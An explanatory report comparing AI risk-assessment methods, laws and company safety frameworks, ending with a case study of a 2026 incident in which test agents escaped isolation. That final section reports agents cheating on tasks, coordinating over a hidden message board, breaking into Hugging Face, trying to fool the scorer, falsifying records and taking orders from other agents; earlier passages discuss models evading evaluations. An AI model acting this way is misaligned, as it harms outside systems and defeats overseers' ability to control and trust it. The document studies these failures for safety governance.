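*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) combines a taxonomy with hazard analysis and a risk matrix, probably more fully than any other work on AI. The four researchers, at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, adapted probabilistic analysis long used in nuclear power into a spreadsheet that assessors use to examine an AI system one feature at a time. They favour breadth because they think a rough answer about the most important dangers is more useful than a precise answer about a minor one.

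Their taxonomy sorts aspects of the system and its surroundings, whereas the MIT repository sorts the risks themselves.

| Category | What it covers | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capabilities | What the system can do | Deductive reasoning, autonomy, use of software tools |
| Domain knowledge | Fields in which its knowledge could be dangerous | Life sciences, software engineering |
| Affordances | What its configuration and surroundings allow | Access to resources, speed and scale, release process |
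| Impact domains | Where the harm ends up | People's health, institutions, ecosystems |

These four categories divide into ten groups and about 60 aspects. The aspects divide into clusters of hazards and then individual hazards, which assessors extend for the system they are assessing, drawing on sources such as the MIT repository and MITRE ATT&CK. Wisakanto and colleagues derived the upper levels by reasoning about what any intelligent system needs in order to perceive and affect the world, so these levels are a typology in Koessler and Schuett's terms.

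The categories overlap on purpose. In the MIT scheme, overlap made it unsafe to add the probabilities of different categories. Overlap is less of a problem here because each group's final rating is the highest rating given to any of its scenarios, and counting a scenario twice doesn't change the maximum.

### One agent, from aspect to report card

A hypothetical AI agent orders fresh food for several supermarket chains. It reads the news and sales figures, forecasts demand and places orders without asking anyone. The assessment covers one year.

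The assessors begin with one aspect of the agent, its access to resources, which here means the chains' money. They then apply what Wisakanto and colleagues call bottleneck analysis, holding everything else about the agent fixed and asking what harm would become possible if this aspect reached its highest plausible level. An agent with no spending limit, for example, could buy thousands of tonnes of tomatoes overnight.

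They then consider harm from competence and from incompetence. A competent agent might correctly foresee a shortage and buy so many tomatoes that small shops can't get any. An incompetent agent might believe a false report of a failed harvest and buy tomatoes that nobody wants. It is important to check for both because tests are mostly designed to find errors, and a system that does its task well can still do harm.

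Next the assessors trace the pathway. For the false report, the source is the agent's access to money, and the hazard next to it is a huge order that no person has approved. The agent reads the report, forecasts a shortage and places the order. The warehouses fill up and the tomatoes rot, which harms the distribution of resources, one of the societal impact domains. The assessors also work backward from the rotten tomatoes, as in a fault tree, which might reveal another cause, such as an agent that repeats an order because the supplier's confirmation never arrived.

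The assessors estimate the likelihood by breaking the pathway into steps. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the agent encounters a convincing false report during the year, a 40% chance that it then places a very large order, and a 25% chance that nobody cancels the order in time. The likelihood for the year is then 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 3%. They estimate the loss at $15 million.

It is better to multiply the estimates before choosing a band. If the assessors knew only that each of three steps had a chance of between 1% and 10%, the chance of all three happening could be from one in a million to one in a thousand, which covers three bands.

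The spreadsheet converts the two bands into a risk level from 0 to 9. Each severity band is defined by deaths and by several other kinds of harm, and the table gives the lowest number of deaths in each.

| Chance | 1 death | 20 | 700 | 40,000 | 3.5 million | 500 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% or more | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 1% to 10% | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
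| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

A ninth row, for chances below one in a trillion, contains only zeros. (Chances between one in 100 million and one in a trillion have no row, though few assessors could tell such numbers apart anyway.)

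The lowest severity band also starts at $10 million in damage and the next at $200 million, so the tomatoes belong in the first column. With a 3% chance, they get a risk level of 4. At this end of the scale, one death counts the same as $10 million in damage, a hundred times the dollar value per death implied by the top level of the 272-expert Delphi study.

Assessors then check for interactions by taking aspects in pairs and asking whether the two together allow something that neither would alone. For example, the agent treats rising prices as a sign of shortage (a habit of reasoning), and copies of it can buy for several chains within minutes (an affordance). When one copy buys tomatoes, the price rises, and the other copies take the rise as proof of a shortage and buy too. The assessors record this as a new scenario, with a loss of $250 million and a 2% chance, which gives level 5. Deeper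 assessments also use a list of 26 "propagation operators", mechanisms by which harm spreads or grows. One of these, correlation, covers many users of a system making the same mistake together.

Throughout, the assessors log their assumptions, their evidence and its quality, and how far the result would change if an assumption were wrong. They might record that the 40% comes from a test in which the agent acted on four of ten false reports, and that real reports may be more convincing. They might also record that if the chance of nobody cancelling the order were 5% instead of 25%, the overall chance would be 0.6% and the level would drop to 3.

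If several people do the assessment, they make their estimates separately, then compare reasons where the estimates differ widely. This procedure is adapted from the Delphi method. If well-justified estimates still differ, the team uses the highest to avoid understating the risk. For example, if a colleague put the buying spree at 0.5%, or level 4, the buying spree's rating would stay at 5.

The report card lists the highest level for each group of aspects, with separate columns for single aspects and for interactions. If the tomato scenarios were the worst in their group, its row would show 4 and 5. Assessors can also map scenarios to six kinds of damage to society, such as "economic system unraveling" for the tomato glut. The card comes with a grid that counts the scenarios in each cell and with the full log. PRA for AI's *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, on the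 project's website, tells users to read all three together.

### Cox's reversal on the larger grid

This matrix has 54 cells, far more than Cox's simplest cases, but it still reverses some rankings. An 11% chance of 800 deaths, or 88 expected deaths, gets level 7. A 0.09% chance of 400 million deaths gets level 6, although its 360,000 expected deaths are about 4,000 times as many. This happens because the severity bands become much wider toward the top. The fifth band runs from 3.5 million to 500 million deaths, so with a tenfold likelihood band, expected deaths can vary more than 1,400-fold within one cell.

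At the mild end, a 90% chance and a 2% chance of the tomato loss both get level 4. A safeguard that cut the chance from 90% to 2% would therefore not change the level on the report card.

Wisakanto and colleagues defend coarse bands by arguing that exact probabilities for unprecedented events would be falsely precise. That justifies wide bands only when an assessor can't tell 4 million deaths from 400 million. When the assessor can, the method preserves the difference in its log. If a regulator received just the report card, all of Cox's objections would apply.

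Taking the maximum gives a system with 20 scenarios at level 6 the same overall level as a system with only one. The grid of counts shows the difference, which is another reason to read it alongside the card.

### Too many scenarios

This method could easily overwhelm an assessor. Sixty aspects make 1,770 pairs, and at half an hour per pair, one person would need about five months of full-time work for the interactions alone. There are more than 34,000 possible groups of three. The assessor has to examine every pair, though many would yield nothing, and the few important entries could be hard to find in a log of thousands.

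Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that the work may be too much for organisations with little time or staff. They suggest relying on known or imagined threats instead of going through the combinations of three. For the rest of the work, they offer 11 protocols that vary in detail, four of which show the range.

| Protocol | What assessors examine | Interactions | Mechanisms of spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
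| AML-008 | A narrower range of the groups | No | No |
| AML-010 | The groups of aspects | No | No |
| AML-120 | The groups, with the aspects in mind | Yes | No |
| AML-221 | Each aspect separately | Yes | Yes |

They recommend AML-120 as the standard. Ten groups make only 45 pairs, which a team could discuss in a few days.

The choice of protocol affects the rating. Because the report card shows the highest level found, looking at more scenarios can raise the rating but never lower it. The food-ordering agent would get a 4 under AML-010, which leaves out interactions, and a 5 under AML-120. A developer who wanted a low rating could choose a shallow protocol. An attentive reader could notice this because each assessment carries a code for the protocol used, but two systems' ratings are comparable only if the codes match and the assessors searched about equally hard.

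### What has been tested

When the 2025 paper appeared, the spreadsheet was an early version in initial user testing. Experts from high-risk industries had reviewed the method, and Wisakanto and colleagues revised it in response. The reviewers particularly liked breaking scenarios into steps, tracing pathways in both directions and recording uncertainty. They also suggested calibration exercises for assessors to do before starting an assessment. Their feedback shows that experienced people find the design sensible, but it doesn't show that the ratings are accurate.

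The paper doesn't measure whether independent assessors agree. The researchers hope the standard format will make such studies possible, and PRA for AI's *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk* lists inconsistent assessments among the method's possible weaknesses. The procedure for comparing estimates within a team can't measure independent agreement, because people who have discussed their reasons are no longer independent. In their own comparison of assessment methods, the researchers give probabilistic risk assessment their highest rating for covering threats to society and their lowest for objectivity.

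Full public case studies on frontier models and a database of known pathways to harm were also still planned in 2025. Accuracy will be harder to establish than agreement, because most severe scenarios have never happened. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest applying the method to past cases where possible and checking later predictions against observable signs.

Researchers could test sooner whether teams agree, by giving several teams the same model, documents and protocol and having them work independently. They would need to compare the teams' scenarios and original estimates as well as their risk levels, because two teams could both report level 8 when one expects a 2% chance of 4 million deaths from a pathogen and the other expects a 9% chance of 400 million deaths from a war.

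## What laws and AI companies' safety frameworks require

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice lets AI developers report their risk estimates as a risk matrix, a score, a probability distribution or plain words. California's SB 53 leaves the choice of method to each company. Both depend heavily on the companies' own safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) counted twelve such frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

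### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, which are roughly risks large enough to affect the whole European market. As Stelling and colleagues explain, a company can demonstrate compliance by signing the Code and giving the EU's AI Office a framework that meets its criteria. Companies that don't sign must still meet these duties, which began in August 2025. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

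A signatory starts from a short taxonomy of four named risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- cyber offence, meaning large and sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, such as interfering in an election by distorting people's behaviour
- loss of control over a model

Under the Code, a company must also look beyond the four named risks for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. This duty is hard to enforce, because a regulator can't easily tell a thorough search that found nothing from a brief one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet both the Code and SB 53, covers only the four named risks.

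The signatory then writes scenarios for each risk and traces the pathways that could lead to the harm. The Code calls this risk modelling, but the pathways don't need to include numbers, so it is closer to threat modelling than to SaferAI's simulations of cyberattacks. The signatory must then estimate the harm's probability and severity, but these estimates can be qualitative, such as "unlikely" or "high".

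Finally, it compares the model with a set of tiers. It must define these tiers by what a model can do, and may add estimates of risk to the definition.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a law about publication. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the heaviest duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish:

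- a framework that describes how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects its models from theft and responds to incidents
- a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of its risk assessments
- any material change to the framework, with reasons, within 30 days

It must also report serious safety incidents to the state, along with summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

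SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage, a much lower threshold than the Delphi study's. The incident must also involve a model that helps with weapons, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. This is another short taxonomy, and it omits manipulation. The company must describe how it assesses these risks, but the law doesn't prescribe scenarios or numbers.

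A company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. Anthropic's revenue was about $65 billion a year in September 2026, so the maximum fine equals roughly eight minutes of revenue, whereas 3% of annual revenue would be almost $2 billion. Stelling and colleagues add that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. If a company has promised only to consider a pause "as appropriate", a prosecutor would struggle to show that it broke the promise, so the law may give companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

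### A risk domain, a threshold, a test and a safeguard

Most companies' frameworks have the same basic design. The company picks a few risk domains, describes a level of dangerous ability in each, tests its models for that ability, and promises extra safeguards for any model that has it. Picking the domains relies on a taxonomy much like the Frontier Model Forum's, and describing the dangerous levels relies on scenarios about what an attacker or a model might do.

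OpenAI has three tiers in each of three domains, summarised here.

| Tier | Chemical and biological weapons | Cyberattacks | Loss of control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Little more help than a search engine, or minor help to experts | Help with known methods of attack | Deceives only in narrow cases when heavily prompted |
| 2 | Helps people with basic training make a known weapon | Lets small groups automate attacks on reasonably protected targets | Works about as well as an expert and can reliably evade many kinds of test |
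| 3 | Helps an expert create a new weapon, or makes one without human help | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems by itself | Outperforms the best experts, and monitoring can't rule out that it is evading control |

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests that measure a model's dangerous abilities indirectly. A low score can help rule out that the model has reached the next tier. Because a high score doesn't prove that it has, experts then try to draw out the dangerous behaviour themselves, and OpenAI makes an overall judgement. It treats any one measurement as a lower bound on the model's ability, because users may later find ways to get more out of the model.

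Manipulation has no tiers. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release will often work better than tests beforehand.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the older document on the company's approach to the most severe risks, gives the clearest account of what happens when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI will not deploy a model at the "High" threshold until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development. An internal group advises on whether the safeguards are enough, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the same group reviews a separate report on the safeguards and assesses the residual risk.

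### Astra and the case for thresholds

In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply its Critical threshold to a model called Astra. After a few days of results, it concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September it had run more evaluations, and in *Path to Astra* it classified Astra as Critical, the first of its models to be placed at that level.

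This speed is the developers' best argument for thresholds. A company can test for a defined ability within days and act on the result without first agreeing on estimates of how many criminals would use the model or how much damage they would do, which SaferAI's risk models need. A threshold also allows for caution. OpenAI, for example, began to respond when it could no longer rule out the ability, without waiting for proof.

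The same summer also showed how a threshold can fail. During testing, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not running its monitoring on that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. If safeguards depend on an estimate of a model's abilities, they will be missing when the developer underestimates the model, which is when they are most needed.

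OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory during reinforcement learning for all models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model. The new system checks every token, or fragment of text, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. It adds about 20% to the computing required. The rule is closer to the nuclear industry's fixed requirements, although it still applies only once a model reaches a set level of ability. A 30-minute delay may also be too long for an agent that can do serious damage in five minutes. OpenAI also announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023.

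### Ability is only one part of risk

Suppose two companies have models that score the same on a test of biological knowledge, and 1,000 people a year try to misuse each one. The first company keeps its model on its own servers and blocks 99% of them. The second lets anyone download its model and can block nobody. Ten people get dangerous help from the first model and 1,000 from the second, but both models have crossed the same threshold. (The numbers are invented.)

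Developers can fairly reply that a threshold is meant as a trigger, not a measure of risk. Once a model crosses it, OpenAI considers the scale and probability of the harm that remains after safeguards. Someone must then decide how much remaining risk is acceptable, and companies are vague about this. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining a limit, often because they used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. SaferAI would start from a measurable limit on risk and estimate the harm directly.

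Thresholds for loss of control can also be hard to test. A model reaches OpenAI's second tier partly by being able to evade detection across many kinds of evaluation, and if it did so during the tests for that tier, it might appear to belong in the first. OpenAI could ask a model to hide an ability and check whether the tests still find it, but finding it would only show that the tests work on models that hide abilities when asked.

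### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a Chinese framework

Companies whose frameworks share a basic design still differ in how they choose risks, build threat models and express likelihood. The Chinese entry below is the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and the AI safety consultancy Concordia AI published in July 2025.

| Developer | Risks covered | Scenarios | Likelihood |
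| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | The Code's four | Threat models decide what to test | Estimated for three of the four, but the framework gives no figures |
| Anthropic | Known and new chemical or biological weapons, misaligned AI in important roles, automated research | Threat models in regular public reports | In words, with reasons |
| Google DeepMind (early 2025) | Domains with critical capability levels | Works back from foreseeable paths to harm | No process for estimating it |
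| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks | Combines the setting, the source of the threat and the model's ability | Green, yellow and red zones |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has moved furthest from fixed tests. Version 3.4 took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current in December. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold or which safeguards will be enough, so it recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" for safety at each threshold. For new biological weapons, for instance, the developer would have to argue that using or stealing the model will not make attackers significantly more likely to cause a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

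Some of Anthropic's thresholds are also hard to test for in a laboratory. One way AI could cross the threshold for automated research is by doubling the rate of AI progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two did before. If more computing and better algorithms together bring a ninefold gain in a normal year, a year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9²). Anthropic would have to observe or predict such a jump and then judge whether AI had plausibly caused much of it.

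Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, although the Code and OpenAI both cover them. Anthropic focuses the policy on the risks it considers most severe and handles legal requirements in other documents. A reader who compares companies by their best-known frameworks could therefore wrongly conclude that their practices differ, when the companies have only described them in different documents.

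A larger change is that Anthropic no longer promises to meet its own industry-wide recommendations regardless of what its competitors do. It argues that if a careful developer pauses alone, careless ones will set the pace. This argument gives weight to marginal risk, which is the risk a company adds to what others already impose. Suppose three companies sell models that could help an attacker, and the yearly chance of an attack is 1% with no such model on the market and 3% with one or more. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its model alone would not reduce the risk, even though together they have tripled it. As a partial safeguard, Anthropic also describes the absolute risk, and requires approval from its board and a separate oversight trust when marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead.

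Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. Each must explain how the company chose its threat models, what the evidence shows about each model, how well the safeguards work, and why the benefits justify the remaining risk. The first, the *Risk Report* of February 2026, deliberately covered only a few catastrophic risks that stood out. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the reports as a welcome gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on the company's own account of itself. Outside review is required only in some cases, such as when a report covers a model that crosses the automated-research threshold and omits information readers would need to judge the risk.

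Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) expresses likelihood in words. It describes a severe, hidden misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour as "very unlikely", and catastrophic harm from it as "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Unless a company ties such words to numbers, readers will supply their own. If a model like this would cause a catastrophe unless something stopped it, a reader who takes the two phrases to mean 1% and 60% gets a risk of 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.4%, while one who takes them to mean 5% and 50% gets 2.5%, about six times as much.

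Google DeepMind's method resembles a fault tree. In February 2025, the company said it could look for the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and define each critical capability level as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to follow one. It added a level for harmful manipulation that September. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer compared the February framework with those of four other companies and found that none of the five had a process for assigning probabilities to risks. The comparison predates Anthropic's Risk Reports and used OpenAI's 2023 framework, so it reflects companies' early practices better than their current ones.

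The Shanghai framework sets two thresholds for each risk. A model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a restricted release, while crossing a red line means suspending development or deployment. The framework's analysis also covers where people will use the model and who might cause harm with it, which partly answers the objection that thresholds measure only a model's abilities. The framework has no legal force, and Ziosi and colleagues class it as an independent proposal, alongside work by Western researchers.

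The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a newer report with many Chinese contributors, would use thresholds more selectively. It recommends setting them in advance where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. It puts prompt response first for frequent, fast-spreading harms such as fraud, and recommends long-term monitoring for slow effects on jobs or education. This seems sensible, since a test before release is unlikely to reveal much about an effect that takes ten years to appear.

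None of these documents makes much use of systems-based analysis. It appears mostly as rules about who makes which decisions, and the STECA study of public documents found that several important responsibilities still had no named owner.

### How outside assessors score the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, all at SaferAI when they did the work, scored each of the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, taken from a model of good risk management that draws on aviation, nuclear power and banking. Under this model, a company sets a limit on risk and then pairs measures of danger with measures of protection. If a measure of danger, such as a score on a hacking test, reaches a certain level, then a measure of protection, such as the share of attacks that a filter blocks, must reach a matching level. If the company can't achieve that protection, it pauses.

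Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best practice found on each criterion. For example, if one company scored 80% on audits and 10% on scenarios, and another scored the reverse, each would average 45%, but the peer ceiling for the two would be 80%.

| Part of risk management | Median | Peer ceiling |
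| --- | --- | --- |
| Identification | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Scores reach their highest level in governance, perhaps because companies can copy practices such as audits and appointing risk officers from other industries, while some methods for analysing AI risk don't exist yet. Even so, seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audits. Most scored near zero on looking for previously unidentified risks. Companies also tended to promise to develop safeguards later rather than specify them in advance, which leaves outsiders with little to check.

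The researchers assessed companies' written commitments rather than their actions, and gave credit for a commitment regardless of its quality, so Anthropic's score of 34% doesn't mean that it manages a third of its risk. One of the researchers, Siméon Campos, was also the lead author of the model from which the criteria came, so a company with a different idea of good practice could dispute the standard. The team did publish a quotation and its reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so others can check them. The scores date from December 2025, before the third version of Anthropic's framework and its Risk Reports.

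*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led study, reached a similar conclusion without giving scores. It compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards such as ISO 31000 and Guide 51. Companies often did not state what they meant by risk, why they had chosen a threshold, or how a test result translated into likelihood and severity. Without that translation, nobody can tell whether a "High" rating for cyberattacks means as much danger as a "High" rating for biological weapons. The study recommends that future standards require companies to link test results to likelihood and severity, and that the standards make tiers comparable across risks.

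Companies' frameworks also have some advantages over the standards. They include practices that general standards rarely cover, such as outside testing of models and channels for reporting serious incidents. They can also change quickly. ISO reviews its standards every five years, while Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Quick changes help when a new model makes existing rules obsolete, but they also make it easier for companies to drop commitments. Stelling and colleagues found that companies had weakened some commitments without a clear justification, which is a good argument for SB 53's requirement that companies publish their reasons for such changes.

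### Safety cases and incomplete lists

Anthropic's "strong argument" is close to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Google DeepMind's early 2025 framework required a safety case before general release of a model that had reached a critical capability level. British nuclear regulation formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

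A safety case is an argument for a conclusion that someone must accept or reject. Its evidence can include a risk model, which estimates harm and can give a high or low result. A safety case for the ferry with the bow door might contain two claims. The first is that the ship can't leave port with the door open, because a switch keeps the engines off until the door has locked, and the switch worked in 500 test starts. The second is that if water gets in anyway, the crew can empty the ship in time, as they did in timed drills.

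Both claims may be true and the evidence sound, but if nobody listed the lorry full of petrol as a hazard, the case will not cover fire. A reviewer could check every step of the argument and find no mistake, because the mistake was made earlier, when the hazards were listed.

A safety case for AI is usually an argument that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that controls would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or that it is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety researchers tend to build the case around the decision to release a finished model. Aviation engineers consider an aircraft safe because of the choices they made throughout its design, and a test flight without a crash is only part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to begin the case before training, base it on hazard identification, and revise it until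 they retire the model. Otherwise it may become what engineers call "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision somebody has already made.

In the August report, Anthropic explicitly claims that its list is complete. The seventh of the eight main claims in its argument about misaligned AI is that "threat modeling is sufficient". The other claims depend on this one, and stating it openly gives critics a specific claim to challenge. The report also lists ways the assessment could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than the company believes.

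Collman and colleagues doubt that anyone can currently support such a claim. They cite Anthropic's 2025 policy, which promised to make a compelling case that the company had not overlooked any substantial threat. The policy left out highly persuasive AI because the company did not yet understand the danger well enough, but that is no evidence that the danger is small. Collman and colleagues want companies to publish an estimate of total risk that includes unknown dangers, much like Kaplan and Garrick's line for "other".

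That number would be little more than a guess, but a developer can also give evidence about its search for hazards by recording which methods it used, who took part, and which past incidents its list had missed. If the list missed several recent incidents, the developer would have good reason to doubt that its threat modelling is sufficient.

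## The methods compared on two hard cases

Nobody seems to have applied taxonomies, scenarios, systems analysis and risk ratings to the same AI danger and compared the results. The comparison below is an informal exercise that does this for one sudden case and one gradual one. The analysis of the sudden case relies partly on hindsight, which makes every method look better than it would have beforehand.

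### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. To see the full extent of their abilities, it used weaker safeguards than its public products have. Each AI agent was supposed to work alone on an isolated computer without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that agents got around these restrictions, broke into Hugging Face, and later gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research network. Most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

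METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

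Many of these agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes in a summary of the same title that the agents found a cheat for every task within four hours. But they believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had got their answers, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the cheat they already had would have worked.

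| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | Security staff respond to an outage that agents caused, and their repairs also erase the message board |
| 8 July | After the tests resume, agents set up a new board |
| 11 July | Agents get into Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 July | The last significant attack on Hugging Face takes place |
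| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate and to begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the agents' activity to the break-in |

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking the platform. The details of the missed warnings come from OpenAI itself. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and response, and the investigators studied almost nothing after 13 July.

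### What a list would have held

In the MIT Domain Taxonomy, the break-in fits at least three subdomains: AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, AI with dangerous capabilities, and risks from several AI systems interacting. It was also a cyberattack, but Saeri and colleagues limit the category for weapons and cyberattacks to people deliberately using AI as a tool. Their dangerous capabilities category covers harm that could equally come from misalignment or an accident. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so by this rule the incident belongs in that category.

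The Causal Taxonomy would classify the incident as caused by an AI, intentional and pre-deployment. Only 13% of the repository's entries concern risks before deployment, so a developer guided by the number of entries would have paid little attention to its internal tests. The multi-agent subdomain does cover this kind of incident. A team working through it could well have asked what would happen if agents in separate tests made contact, but the category would not have helped the team notice that some agents had already done so.

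A list of scenarios written in June would probably have included part of what happened. Researchers have known for a decade about reward hacking, in which an AI system gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* mentions agents at Anthropic that escaped their test environments to cheat, and dozens of other incidents that METR had documented across the major AI companies. Some of these reports may have appeared too late to help, but scenario writers could easily have imagined one agent leaving its test environment to steal the answers.

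The rest was much harder to foresee. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, another of the investigators, describes five things she had got wrong. After reading OpenAI's first announcement, she assumed that a few agents had escaped separately and wanted the answer keys. She did not expect so many agents, so much messaging or their interest in the scorer. She also did not expect agents to risk failing their own tasks to help the group, or to falsify records of what they had done. An experienced researcher did not guess these things even after learning of the break-in, so a workshop would have been very unlikely to guess them beforehand.

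Published scenarios were not much closer. Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a pathway for sudden loss of control that starts with a superintelligent AI and proceeds to biological weapons and drones. A developer who took that as the standard picture of lost control would have had little reason to look at agents cheating on a test.

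Even for the simple scenario of one escaping agent, a bow-tie diagram would have shown that safety in the July tests depended almost entirely on isolation. OpenAI's public products surround a model with instructions, an automatic review of risky actions, and other filters. The company also monitored the written reasoning of models in much of its internal work. The July tests had none of these protections. OpenAI later found that its monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

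### Who could have stopped the tests

In an STPA of the tests, the hazard would be that agents can act on systems outside the test. The controllers include the security staff and the people who run the tests, and their main control actions are to start, stop and restart a run. Three unsafe control actions match what happened.

| Unsafe control action | What happened | What an analyst could have asked in June |
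| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody stops the agents | Agents kept finding ways around the restrictions after a team noticed the first signs in late May | Who has to hear about an agent that reaches the internet, and who may stop the run? |
| Someone restarts the tests while the hazard remains | The tests resumed although the leaders of the July response did not know how significant the agents' messages were | What must staff establish before a restart? |
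| Someone stops the tests too late | OpenAI began stopping runs eight days after agents got into Hugging Face's servers | Can staff notice and stop an agent faster than it can do harm? |

Analysts can ask these questions without knowing how agents might escape or why they would want to. This is an advantage over the scenario list, which would have depended on someone guessing the sequence of events.

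Carlucci and colleagues had asked similar questions about AI developers in general the month before, and theirs is the published analysis that most closely matches the incident. They found that public documents named nobody with the authority to pause a model, and that a stop command could come too late. Both findings fit the July tests well. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve a restart.

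It was still not a prediction, because Carlucci and colleagues studied a coding agent in everyday use and assumed that monitoring covered it, but monitoring did not cover the July tests. They also considered a pattern in which an agent leaks information as a side effect of its work, but dropped it because it seemed unrealistic with the safeguards they had assumed.

Their diagram contains a single agent, and an analyst diagramming the July tests would probably also have left out links between agents, since OpenAI intended them to be isolated. But some agents took orders from others. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another posted "GO" on the message board, which the first took as authorisation. In STPA's terms, the second agent had become a controller. An analyst could have found this by asking what else might send an agent instructions, but the method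 doesn't guarantee that anyone will ask.

OpenAI's new procedure deals with the delay more directly. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. They no longer have to prove first that something is wrong. Monitoring may itself take 30 minutes to raise the alert, so an agent could have about an hour before it is paused. A pause at that point would have been soon enough in July, when agents took nearly three days to get from the new message board to running code on Hugging Face's servers.

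### Numbers without a precedent

Expert forecasts would have helped little here. The Delphi panel estimated harm from whole categories of risk over five years, which gave OpenAI no particular reason to worry about one set of tests in July.

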